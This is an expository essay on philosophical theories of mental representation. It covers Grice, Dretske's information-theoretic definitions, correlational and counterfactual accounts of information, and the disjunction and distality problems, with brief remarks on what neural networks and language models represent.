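# Can physical correlation ground meaning? Information, biological function and what neural networks represent

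## What a theory of representation has to explain

A theory of representation explains what makes one thing mean, or be about, another. Smoke means fire, and the word "fire" means fire, but in different ways. If the smoke came from a smoke machine and there was no fire, it did not mean fire, and people merely took it to. But someone who shouts "fire" in a building that is not burning has still used a word that means fire, and has said something false.

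Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called these relations natural and non-natural meaning. His example of natural meaning is measles spots, because nobody can say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" without contradiction. His example of non-natural meaning is three rings of the bell on a bus, which mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and half the seats are empty. We can also put what the rings mean in quotation marks (they mean "the bus is full") and ask what somebody meant by them, but neither makes sense for spots. Natural meaning attaches to facts, so we can say that the fact that a patient has the spots means that the patient has measles. The fact that the bell rang three times may also mean something naturally, for instance that the bell is in working order, but this is different from what the rings mean.

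Natural meaning seems open to scientific study. A tree's rings correlate with its age, and a neuron's firing correlates with a stimulus. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) uses a related but weaker notion than Grice's, on which smoke from the windows of a house carries information about a fire because it makes a fire inside more probable. It is harder to explain in physical terms how a representation can be false and still have its meaning. The following sections are about whether correlation can give rise to this kind of meaning and, if correlation is not enough, what else is needed.

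### Vehicles and contents

A *vehicle* is the physical state or event that does the representing, such as a line of ink or a pattern of firing in a brain. Its *content* is what it represents. Content fixes a *correctness condition*, which is how the world has to be for the vehicle to be accurate. *Misrepresentation* happens when a vehicle occurs but that condition does not hold. When a rat is in a maze, for example, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, fire according to where the rat is. The firing is the vehicle and the rat's location is the content. If the cells for the wrong place fire, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Some vehicles work more like orders than reports. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes these as satisfied when the world changes to match them, so they fail if the world does not then change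 in that way.

Vehicles produce all of a representation's effects. Shea illustrates this with the Moniac, a computer that uses water in tanks to model the flow of money through the British economy. The water levels stand for national income, imports and tax. The water moves as it does because of the pipes and the physics of water, and it would move in the same way if nobody had ever heard of tax. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* also separates vehicle from content, using an adding device in which two physical states together cause a third. Under a suitable mapping from states to numbers, the causes stand for 2 and 3 and the effect stands for 5, and the device adds because every such transition matches a sum. What makes a state a vehicle is then a separate question from what makes this mapping the right one.

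Error is puzzling because we cite it to explain why the rat missed the food, yet it seems to make no difference to how one neuron drives the next. Whether the rat's cells represent its location correctly depends on where the rat is standing, which is a fact outside its skull.

### Borrowed meaning and underived meaning

The Moniac's tanks stand for income and tax because people built them to and read them that way. Their meaning comes from an interpreter. Grice's account of non-natural meaning shows how speech might get its meaning from people in a similar way. A photograph of a man's wife behaving too familiarly with someone else will make him suspicious whatever he thinks of the motives of the person showing it, and even if he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the artist meant to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling. Grice holds that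 only the drawing has non-natural meaning. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce a belief, or some other effect within the audience's control, through the audience's recognition of that intention.

Philosophers still argue over whether this is the right account of speech. It takes for granted that intentions and beliefs are already about things, so it explains the meaning of words by the content of thoughts. The content of thoughts can't be explained in the same way. If my thought about dogs had its content only because somebody interpreted it, the interpreter's thought would need content too, and so on without end. Shea points out that a popular answer has the same problem. On that answer, the concept of a dog is about dogs because it calls up images of dogs, the sound of barking and the feel of fur, but this leaves unexplained what makes the images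 about dogs.

So at least some states must have *underived* content, meaning content that does not come from an interpreter or from other contentful states. Underived content can still depend on a state's surroundings, causes or history, as it does in most of the theories discussed below, so it need not be intrinsic to the state in the way that mass is intrinsic to a stone.

### The naturalist project

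Naturalists about content want to specify, in non-semantic terms, the conditions under which a state has a given content. Egan quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's summary of the motive: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." According to Shea (2013), a naturalistic account gives an explanatory connection between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative, and it must be compatible with there being no difference in content without some physical difference. It need not give a reductive definition of content, since many sciences deal with properties that nobody can reduce to basic physics.

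The ban on semantic terms also covers words that are less obviously semantic. A theory can't explain why a neural state means *cat* by saying that the animal uses it to inform itself about cats, because "inform" already contains the notion the theory was meant to explain. The theory also has to explain what gives a state its content, which is a different question from how researchers discover that content. A neuroscientist can have excellent evidence that certain cells track location without having any view on what turns tracking into representing.

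The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* divides the task into explaining why a state has any content and explaining why it has that content rather than some other. According to the entry, the debate has tended to concentrate on the second. Shea tries to explain both with a single account.

### Four demands

A theory of representation has to allow for error, meaning that a state can occur when its content does not fit the facts. This rules out the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Because a fox caused the belief, its content under this theory cannot be *cat*. It can at most be *cat or small fox*, which makes Joan's belief true. Any other apparent mistake would likewise add its cause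 to the content and so count as correct. This is known as the disjunction problem.

A theory should also give representations **reasonably determinate content**. When someone looks at a dog, the resulting brain state has causal links to the dog, to a brown furry object of medium size, and to a pattern of light on the retina. A theory that provides no way to choose among these doesn't specify what the state represents. Egan notes that this demand is tied to the previous one, because we cannot say when a state is inaccurate unless its accuracy condition is definite. Shea holds that content should be as fine-grained as the explanations that use it. If the difference between *dog* and *brown furry object* never bears on why an animal succeeds or fails, a theory may leave open which of them the state represents.

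**Not everything represents.** The philosopher William Ramsey, whose conditions Egan lists, calls the failure to meet this demand pan-representationalism. Correlations are everywhere, so if correlation were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere too. Requiring the correlation to serve a purpose does not automatically solve the problem. In an example that Shea takes from Ramsey, pulling a rifle's trigger moves a firing pin, which ignites the primer and sends the bullet out of the barrel. The pin's movement correlates with the finger's, as the designers intended. A loose enough theory would imply that the pin represents that someone has pressed the trigger, and instructs the cartridge to fire. But the causal sequence from finger to bullet already accounts for everything the rifle does, and talk of content only repeats it.

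**An explanatory role.** The rifle raises a worry about brains as well. If vehicles do all the causing, we can fully explain what the rat does without mentioning content. Light and smells affect its senses, neurons affect other neurons, and muscles move the rat. Shea accepts that such an explanation always exists in principle, and requires content to improve on it. Content helps when we ask how the animal behaves in its environment. The rat reaches the food from many starting points and by many different movements. A list of muscle contractions does not show what those journeys have in common. We can show it by citing the food's location and the internal states that correctly represent it. Errors explain failures in the same way. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. Some theorists also require content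 to explain something that nothing else could. Shea reasonably thinks this is too strong, since we do not hold other explanations to that standard.

Egan doubts that any naturalistic relation will meet these demands together. A relation with enough clauses to pin content down may become so baroque that nobody can see why it should determine content. Egan accepts representational vehicles but, in the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a book published in 2025, describes content as a gloss that theorists put on a causal account for their own purposes. For example, a frog's visual neurons respond to flies, which are both frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist interested in the frog's place in its environment may choose *fly* as the content, and one interested in how the prey-catching mechanism works may choose *small dark moving thing*. On this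 view neither choice is wrong, and a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a chosen gloss.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book, finds this argument unpersuasive. Orlandi argues that our inability to say exactly what the neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that our interests settle the matter. Some attributions are plainly worse than others because of how the mechanism works and the environment it works in. Heemskerk (2025) goes further and argues that content in certain neuroscientific studies passes Egan's tests for being a genuine part of a theory. Orlandi seems right that disagreement about what the frog's neurons represent falls well short of showing that there is no fact about it. But realists still have to explain what that fact consists in, and most of the theories in the following sections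 are attempts to do so.

### Artificial networks, and three questions to keep apart

The same demands apply to machines that learn. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical *weight*. The network takes numbers as input. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on their connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the result, which is its *activation*. The activations of a whole layer, written as a list, form an activation vector. *Training* sets the weights. A loss function scores how badly the network did on an example, and gradient descent calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly that way. This is repeated over millions or billions of examples. *The Philosophy of Language Models*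 (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the main stage for a language model is *pretraining*, in which the network learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further, typically on example answers to prompts and on responses that people have ranked.

Activation vectors are the natural candidates for vehicles in such a network, and a researcher with access to the model can record every one of them, which nobody can do with a brain. We can ask whether these vectors represent anything, whether the words the model prints have meaning, and whether the model understands those words. Arguments about language models often confuse these three questions, although familiar cases show that they can have different answers. A printed railway timetable contains meaningful words but has no internal representations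 and no understanding. The rat has internal states that represent places, if neuroscientists are right, but no words. Someone who copies out a sentence in a language they cannot read produces meaningful words and has contentful thoughts while doing it, but does not understand the sentence.

Millière and Buckner discuss the meaning of a model's outputs separately from its internal representations. Much of the debate about outputs concerns whether words can inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. Emma Borg, one of the philosophers they survey, holds that a model's outputs can have meaning in this way even though the model lacks what conscious understanding requires. "Understanding" is the least settled term. Millière and Buckner warn that authors in different disciplines use it differently, so two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about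 whether it understands. An experiment might show that an activation vector represents whether a noun is singular or plural, but it would leave open whether the printed noun refers to anything and whether the model understands the sentence.

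## Correlation, counterfactual dependence and information

Fire is more probable when there is smoke (correlation), fire causes smoke (causation), and usually there would have been no smoke without the fire (counterfactual dependence). Two events can stand in one of these relations without standing in the others. Philosophers who try to explain meaning in terms of information disagree about which relation information consists in and how strong it has to be. Most of them start from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, written for engineers who sent messages over noisy channels such as telephone lines.

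### What mutual information measures

Shannon's theory treats a source as something that can be in several states, each with its own probability. The *entropy* of the source is the average uncertainty about which state it is in:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing the signal at a receiver reduces that uncertainty:

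I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) = Σ P(s, r) log₂ [P(s | r) / P(s)]

The sum covers every combination of a state s and a signal r, and weights each by how often it occurs. For each combination, the logarithm compares the probability of the state after the signal with its probability before. This is the *pointwise information gain*, which is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, recommends it as a measure of how much information one signal carries about one state.

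Suppose a building has a 0.01 probability of fire on any night. Its alarm sounds in 95% of fires and on 2% of nights without one. In 10,000 nights we expect 100 fires, 95 of which set off the alarm, and 198 false alarms. So 95 of the 293 alarms come with a fire, and the probability of fire given the alarm is about 0.32, which is 32 times what it was before, a gain of about 5 bits. But the mutual information between fire and alarm is only about 0.05 bit.

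| Combination | Nights in 10,000 | Pointwise gain (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire, alarm | 95 | +5.02 | +0.048 |
| No fire, alarm | 198 | −0.55 | −0.011 |
| Fire, silence | 5 | −4.28 | −0.002 |
| No fire, silence | 9,702 | +0.01 | +0.013 |

The average is small because on 97% of nights there is no fire and no alarm, and the silence barely changes the probability of no fire, which was already nearly certain. The average cannot exceed the entropy of the source, which is only about 0.08 bit, and the alarm removes about 60% of that entropy.

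Mutual information doesn't specify what a particular signal is about. A fire alarm rewired to sound exactly when it would have been silent would have the same mutual information with fire, but its sound would be evidence that there is no fire. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, makes the general point with two messages, one that a grandmother has had a stroke and one that a daughter is getting married. We can average how much information the two messages carry, but their contents have no average.

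### Dretske's definition

Dretske therefore keeps the conditional probabilities in Shannon's theory and drops the averaging. On the 1981 definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. The condition on k alone excludes anything that was already certain without the signal.

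The fire alarm fails this test, since 0.32 is well below 1. It fails because it gives false alarms; missing fires would not make it fail. An alarm that missed nine fires in ten would still carry the information that there is a fire whenever it sounded, as long as it never sounded without one. An alarm that caught every fire but also sounded on one fireless night in a thousand would not carry that information. Dretske does allow some signals to carry the information that something is *probably* so, but this doesn't help our alarm, because when it sounds there is probably no fire.

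A receiver's background knowledge can let a signal carry information it would not otherwise carry. In Dretske's example, a chess player learns that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. This carries the information that the knight is on a particular other square, but only for someone who knows that pieces already occupy the rest of the squares it could have moved to. Similarly, if burnt toast caused all the false alarms, then for a resident who knew that nobody was making toast, the alarm's sound would carry the information that there is a fire.

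This is a problem for a naturalist, because knowledge is already about things, and a theory of content cannot presuppose it. Dretske answers that k can be eliminated. The receiver's knowledge came from earlier signals, and if we trace it back far enough, we should reach signals whose information depended on no prior knowledge. Scarantino notes that nobody has worked this out in detail. The 1981 book also gives a definition without k, which requires a law of nature or logic to guarantee that s is F given r. This avoids the circularity, but the definition is even harder to satisfy.

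Dretske argues that real instruments can reach a probability of 1, even though a voltmeter's spring might weaken or a prankster might interfere with its leads. He says we work out probabilities against a background of stable circumstances, or *channel conditions*, and set the probability that these will fail at zero. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it contains dust and air. Dretske admits that deciding what is stable enough to count is partly a pragmatic matter. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) restates his definition in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and uses it to clarify channel conditions and the related idea of a relevant alternative. Roughly, an alarm carries the information that there is a fire if there is a fire in every relevant possibility in which it sounds, so whether it carries that information depends on which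 possibilities are relevant.

Scarantino doubts that channel conditions can save the definition. Children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door, and unlike a broken wire, these children are a normal part of the doorbell's environment. Similarly, burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm when there is no fire. We could declare toast irrelevant so that the alarm meets the definition, but if we are free to do that, we can make almost any signal meet it.

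Dretske's definition also implies that information survives copying, which he calls the *xerox principle*. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, if a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske describes this information as nested in the information that the bell is ringing. Logical consequences are nested too, so a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. A signal therefore usually has many informational contents, whereas a sentence can have a single meaning. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his statement means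 only that he won't come, even if it also carries the information that he speaks English or dislikes the host.

### Must the probability be 1?

Dretske gives three arguments for requiring a probability of 1. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, information could fail to reach the end of a chain even though every link transmitted it, because each link might have a probability of 0.91 while the probability connecting the two ends was below 0.9. Third, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know just from this that a ball drawn at random is red, and Dretske asks why we should say that they have the *information* that it is red. No threshold below 1 seems to preserve the connection between information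 and knowledge, and any choice of one would be arbitrary.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes (1983) accepts the first two consequences and sees nothing wrong with them. The more premises an inference depends on, the more we often doubt its conclusion, and we expect copies of copies to get worse. I think Suppes is right about conjunctions but accepts the consequence about chains a little too readily. Information decays steadily along a chain if each link depends only on the one before it. Without that condition, each link can raise the probability of the next while the first lowers the probability of the last. For example, if a die lands on 1, it certainly landed below 4, and landing below 4 raises the probability of a 2 or a 3 from one third to two thirds, but landing on 1 rules out both.

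Suppes mainly objects that hardly anything meets Dretske's standard. Geiger counters always miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to say that they give physicists no information. Scientists have had a theory of measurement error since the eighteenth century because they do not expect errors to disappear. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem and adds examples from biology and psychology. Monkeys' alarm calls, frowns, tracks in the snow and bees' dances do not give what they signal a probability of 1, yet researchers say they all carry information. The bag of balls example does show that *having the information that* something is so is close to knowing it. But animals have to rely on uncertain signals, and a definition that excludes nearly all such signals cannot be much help in explaining how animals' brains represent the world.

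### Raising the probability

The simplest repair is to require only that a signal change the probability of what it signals. Shea (2007) says that a state R carries *correlational information* that a condition C obtains if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time, the chance of C is higher when R occurs than when it does not. Our alarm easily meets this requirement, since the probability of fire is 0.32 when it sounds and about 0.0005 when it doesn't.

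Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, warns that people also use "correlation" in a different sense, to mean how often two things occur together. If 70% of days with a red dawn are dry, red dawns and dry weather often occur together. But if 70% of all other days are dry too, dry weather is no more likely after a red dawn, and on Shea's account the dawn carries no information about whether the day will be dry.

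This approach needs no arbitrary threshold, because a signal either changes a probability or doesn't. It gives up the link with knowledge, which Scarantino accepts. On Scarantino's analysis, Dretske failed to distinguish between a signal changing the probability of a state and a signal leaving that probability high. A full description of a signal's informational content should report both the change and the resulting probability for every state of the source. For the alarm, fire has gained about 5 bits and now has a probability of 0.32, while the absence of fire has lost about half a bit and has a probability of 0.68. A resident deciding whether to leave needs the probabilities, but they don't show whether the alarm affected them. Scarantino also prefers to say that the alarm carries information *about* a fire, because "the information that there is a fire" suggests that there definitely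 is one.

A signal can then carry information about something that is not there. A false fire alarm still raises the probability of fire, so it isn't a misrepresentation. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objects that black clouds are a sign of rain only when rain actually comes. Scarantino replies with an imaginary fever that raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99, lowers that of dengue from 0.1 to 0.0001, and raises that of flu only from 0.1 to 0.1001. If all three are non-accidental patterns, Millikan's view makes the fever a sign of whichever disease the patient has, even dengue. Millikan could say that a negative correlation is the wrong kind of pattern, but this would rule out only dengue and not flu, where the correlation is positive but negligible.

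### Signs that work locally

The figure of 0.32 depends on how common fires are. If we install the same alarm in a building where the probability of fire is 1 in 10,000, the probability of fire when it sounds is only about 0.005. Any building belongs to many classes (offices, old buildings, buildings in this street) with different rates of fire, and the probability changes with the class we choose. Millikan thinks this *reference class problem* leaves Shea's definition without any definite meaning.

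Millikan's own account of natural signs starts from the needs of animals. *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) argues that information in Dretske's original sense leaves out most of what animals have to find out about their surroundings, and proposes a softer notion. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* describes the version she had developed by 2004, in which natural signs are *locally recurrent*. For example, quail in one wood may leave tracks that look just like those of pheasants in a neighbouring wood. The tracks are signs of quail in the first wood and of pheasants in the second, and an animal can learn from them if it can tell which wood it is in. Such signs can also form chains, as when a pattern on the retina is a sign of tracks, which are a sign of quail.

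Millikan holds that the correlation must persist through the domain for a reason and be strong enough to have influenced how animals use the sign, through learning or natural selection. In a reply to Shea, Millikan argues that simple representational systems need this locally recurrent information and that correlational information cannot replace it. Millikan later answers the reference class problem by restricting the class to cases that the animal or its species has actually sampled. Stegmann points out that information then depends on who uses it. Apart from its users, "out there are just correlations", which become information for the organisms that exploit them.

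Scarantino likes this answer but wants a more general one, on which information is always relative to background data. He thinks information can still be objective, just as a car's speed is objective although it is relative to an observer. The probabilities are either relations of evidential support or rational degrees of belief given the data. This account also covers one-off events, which have no frequencies. The fizzing of a particular bomb makes it rational to expect an explosion even if nobody has built another bomb like it. But evidence and belief are awkward starting points for a theory of content, because they already involve propositions, and Scarantino concedes that information on this account is mind-dependent. To explain what gives a mental state its content, it seems better to use objective chances or frequencies and let the organism's environment fix the reference class, as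 Millikan suggests.

### Counterfactual accounts

Another way to avoid these difficulties is to do without probabilities. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed in 2006 that r carries the information that s is F if r would not have occurred had s not been F. They require this conditional to be non-vacuously true, so that a signal does not carry information about things that could not have been otherwise, such as truths of arithmetic. The account does not refer to what the receiver knows. It also avoids a puzzle about chance. If chances are tendencies of a situation to produce outcomes, the chance of an alarm given a fire can be understood as the fire's tendency to set off the alarm. It is harder to see what the chance of a fire given an alarm could be, since alarms have no tendency to produce fires.

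On this account, when a fire sets off our alarm, the sound usually does carry the information that there is a fire, because the alarm would have been silent without one. A false alarm sounds the same but doesn't carry that information, because there is no fire. Cohen and Meskin thus keep Dretske's principle that information is always true, but they don't require a probability of 1.

*Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008), also by Scarantino, objects that the account fails to recognise some genuine cases of information transmission. A shell game illustrates how this might happen. A pea is under one of four shells, and a player who has already found the first two empty lifts the third and finds it empty too. The player has surely now received the information that the pea is under the fourth. But the counterfactual condition fails, because if the pea had not been under the fourth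 shell, it could have been under the first or second, and the third would still have been empty. Cohen and Meskin can reply that the player's knowledge rests on all three observations, which together depend on where the pea is. This seems a fair reply, but it attributes the information to the whole series of signals, whereas Dretske's k allows us to say what the last signal added.

### Common causes and coincidences

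Counterfactuals have a longer history in the theory of causation. One event can cause another even if the second would have happened without it. Collins begins *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* with Suzy, who shatters a bottle by throwing a rock at it. If a friend was standing by, ready to throw if she didn't, her throw still caused the bottle to shatter, though it would have shattered anyway.

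An alarm can be in the same position if a timer is certain to set it off at noon for a drill, but a fire sets it off at exactly noon, just before the timer can. The fire causes the alarm to sound, but the alarm would have sounded without it. The sound also doesn't make a fire any more probable, because an alarm at noon was certain either way. Someone who knows about the timer learns nothing about the fire from hearing the alarm. So an effect can fail to carry information about its cause, on both the probabilistic and the counterfactual accounts.

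The opposite happens when two events have a common cause. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and later brings a storm. The reading raises the probability of the storm but doesn't cause it, and nobody could bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. It is less clear whether the reading depends counterfactually on the storm. It sounds right to say that if no storm had been coming, the barometer would not have fallen, but to reach that conclusion we have to reason backwards from the absence of the storm to the absence of its cause, and then forwards to the barometer. Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals usually forbid such *backtracking*, because it would make the later storm a cause of the earlier reading. Someone who analyses information in terms of counterfactuals has to permit backtracking in at least some cases, or deny that barometers carry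 information about future weather.

Some correlations lack even a common cause of this simple kind. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim in that direction reach deeper water, which has less oxygen. Neither magnetic north nor the lack of oxygen causes the other, and in the southern hemisphere the correlation is reversed. Millikan still counts it as non-accidental, because the two conditions persist together for stable reasons. Some theories of content hold that a state represents what it has the function of being caused by, and others that it represents what it has the function of covarying with. *Seeing Past Causes* compares the two and argues that the causal version cannot fully explain behaviour. The bacteria support this conclusion, since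 the oxygen level explains why swimming north helps them but has no effect on their magnets.

Accidental regularities are harder to classify. Dretske imagines that whenever one person dials a certain number, someone else happens to dial another, so two phones always ring together. Yet one phone's ringing would carry no information about who was dialling the other. Dretske says that pure coincidence doesn't change the conditional probabilities, which is true only if probabilities reflect laws or tendencies and not just what happens to occur together. The test is whether the correlation would hold in other circumstances. A thermometer in my room carries information about the temperature there because it would have read differently had the room been colder. It carries no information about the temperature in your room, even if both rooms are at 72°F. Dretske later relaxed the demand for a law,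 requiring only that something explain why the correlation persists.

Scarantino thinks accidental correlations can carry information too. Suppose that every coin in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket happens to be silver. If you know this, and someone tells you that a certain coin is in the pocket, you get the information that it is silver. This is hard to deny, but it depends mostly on your already knowing the generalisation. A simple organism has no such knowledge, and can benefit only from a correlation that continues to hold while it learns or evolves. Scarantino agrees that reliably transmitted information is probably needed to ground representation, so the correlations that ground it may still have to be non-accidental.

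Researchers who work on brains and machines often use a notion close to Shea's. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find that the least demanding concept of representation in neuroscience and computer science requires only that an internal state depend statistically, and not spuriously, on something in the world. They point out that causes then represent their effects, as well as the reverse. If an alarm makes fire more probable, a fire also makes the alarm more probable, so the fire carries correlational information about the alarm.

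## Why correlation alone does not settle what a signal means

On Dretske's definition nothing can carry false information, and this yields a short argument that representing is not the same as carrying information.

1. A representation can be false. A farmer can think that there is a cow in the field when there isn't one.
2. A state carries the information that there is a cow only if there is a cow, because the probability of a cow given that state has to be 1.
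3. So representing that there is a cow is not the same as carrying the information that there is a cow.

Dretske accepts this argument. Correlations can be more or less reliable, but, as Fodor writes in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". One way to avoid the conclusion is to choose a weaker kind of information. On Shea's definition, a state only has to raise the probability of what it is about, so the farmer's state can carry information about cows even when no cow is there.

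But this doesn't yet make the state false. When a fire alarm goes off, it raises the probability of fire, smoke, burnt toast and a current in its own circuit. If the alarm represented all of these, then when toast set it off, the content *fire* would be false and the others true. To say simply that the alarm is wrong, we need a reason to think it represents fire and not toast.

### A horse on a dark night

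Suppose a farmer has a brain state, COW, that we would like to describe as the thought that a cow is there. Cows usually cause it, but on a dark night a horse sometimes does. We want to say that COW means *cow* and that the farmer has mistaken the horse for a cow.

Saying that COW represents whatever it correlates with best does not give this result. COW correlates better with *cow or horse in the dark* than with *cow*, because the longer description covers all the same cases and the horses too. COW would therefore mean *cow or horse in the dark*, and the farmer looking at the horse would be right. This is the disjunction problem, which also arose for the simplest causal theory in the example of Joan's fox. Fodor's 1984 paper made it famous, although Dretske had discussed essentially the same difficulty a year earlier.

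However, "correlates best" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the farmer looks at the field 1,000 times. There is a cow 400 times, a horse in the dark 100 times, and neither the other 500 times. Cows produce a certain cow-like pattern on the farmer's retina 90% of the time, horses in the dark produce it 40% of the time, and nothing else produces it. The pattern triggers COW 95% of the time, and COW never occurs without it. COW then occurs 380 times, 342 of them with a cow and 38 with a horse in the dark.

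| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given COW | Probability of COW, given the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cow | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Horse in the dark | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Cow or horse in the dark | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Cow-like retinal pattern | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Fodor's argument uses the middle column, where a disjunction can never score lower than either of its parts. In the right-hand column, *cow* scores higher than the disjunction because horses in the dark trigger COW less effectively than cows do. So a theory on which a state represents its most effective cause can avoid the disjunction problem, at least in this case. But the retinal pattern triggers COW more effectively than the cow does, so the theory implies that COW doesn't represent cows.

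### Cow, light or retina

The cow reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to COW. COW correlates with every stage of this process, and a theory has to explain why it represents the cow and not the light or the pattern. Philosophers call this the distance problem or the distality problem. A theory can let some states represent retinas, but if it implies that all perceptual beliefs are about retinas, it rules out perceptual beliefs about cows.

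The pattern's high score in the right-hand column does not depend on the numbers in the example. If cows affect COW only through the pattern, then

P(COW | cow) = P(pattern | cow) × P(COW | pattern) + P(no pattern | cow) × P(COW | no pattern).

The probability of COW when a cow is present is a weighted average of its probability with the pattern (0.95) and without it (0). This average is below 0.95 unless cows always produce the pattern. So the nearer cause always makes COW at least as probable as the more distant one does.

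The other measure, how probable something is given COW, sometimes favours the cow. Cows look different from the front and from behind, so COW might follow any of several visual patterns, and each pattern is less probable given COW than a cow is. But this measure also favours *cow or horse in the dark* over *cow*.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that this difficulty is quite general. They consider eight theories that use only the probabilities linking a state to its possible causes, and 240 combinations of them. Some of these theories solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distance problem, but none solves both. The tests are lenient, since a theory passes if it gives the right answer on even one possible assignment of probabilities. Two further theories, based on the standard correlation coefficient and on mutual information, also fail the distance test.

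Roche and Sober did find one formula that passes both tests. It squares the probability of the candidate given the state and subtracts the square of the candidate's original probability. But they admit that the formula looks strange, and they give no reason for squaring rather than, say, cubing. It also fails if we add the natural assumption that cows and horses in the dark each raise the probability of COW. They still think the purely probabilistic approach is worth pursuing, but their results suggest that adding something other than probabilities is more promising.

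### Correlations are everywhere

A formula that picked out a single best correlate for every state would also assign contents to things that don't represent anything. In Fodor's example, the diameter of a coin in his pocket varies slightly with his body temperature and with the air temperature. We have no reason to say that the coin represents the air temperature and misrepresents it when he has a fever.

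Tree rings raise the same difficulty. A tree normally adds one ring a year, but a drought can interfere with this, and we can imagine insects that bore marks just like rings. Correlation alone doesn't settle whether these marks misrepresent the tree's age or correctly represent the insects. Fodor thinks tree rings represent age only because of the interests of the people who look at them.

A signal can also correlate with two things that always occur together. In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan points out that a mental state bears the same natural relations to cows as it does to cow stages, which are short temporal slices of cows. A cow is present exactly when a cow stage is, so probabilities cannot determine which of the two the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation also doesn't settle what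 the internal states of machine-learning models represent.

### Fixing content during learning

Dretske's 1981 solution was that a state acquires its content during a period of learning. A teacher shows a child cows close up and in daylight, to ensure that the signals carry the information that these are cows. The child develops an internal state that responds selectively to this information. The state's content is the most specific information it carries about the thing in front of the child, so it means *cow* and not *animal*. After the lessons, poorer signals can trigger the same state, which still means *cow* but can now be false.

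Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless". There is no definite moment at which children stop learning a concept and start using it in earnest, and the difference between truth and falsity shouldn't depend on such a vague boundary. The proposal also doesn't allow for error in unlearned states.

Fodor's main objection is that the proposal doesn't solve the disjunction problem even if we can say exactly when learning ends. Suppose the child never saw a horse in the dark during the lessons, but sees one the following night and takes it for a cow. If the horse had appeared during the lessons, it would have triggered COW then too. For Dretske, information depends on what would have happened as well as what did, so the lessons linked COW to *cow or horse in the dark*. Fodor notes that Dretske reasons the same way elsewhere, when he says that if a planet has two liquids that both pass for water,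 and someone there learns the concept from samples of only one, the concept covers both.

Dretske could reply that a teacher would have corrected a child for calling a horse a cow. Fodor objects that content would then depend on the teacher's intention to reward only responses to cows, and intentions already have content. This objection seems right about teachers, but correction doesn't always need a teacher. An animal that eats a poisonous berry, mistaking it for an edible one, will get sick whatever anyone intends. Still, this reply appeals to consequences for the animal as well as to correlations, which brings it close to theories based on biological function.

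### Ideal conditions

Another proposal is to count only the correlations that hold in ideal or normal conditions. In good light and at close range, the farmer never mistakes a horse for a cow. Only cows cause COW in these conditions, so COW means *cow*, and it is an error when a horse causes COW in the dark.

It is difficult to say which conditions are ideal without mentioning content. Daylight is good for recognising cows but bad for recognising stars. If we choose the ideal conditions for each state by asking when it responds to the right things, we have already assumed what it represents. For instruments, we can use their purpose to decide. A voltmeter that reads zero because its terminals are corroded is wrong, and its reading doesn't mean *no voltage or corroded terminals*, because we know what a voltmeter is for. In 1984 Fodor thought we could safely appeal to normal conditions only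 where there was a purpose of this kind, which nature could perhaps supply. He also accepted that beliefs formed in normal conditions would then have to be true. He later rejected this whole approach.

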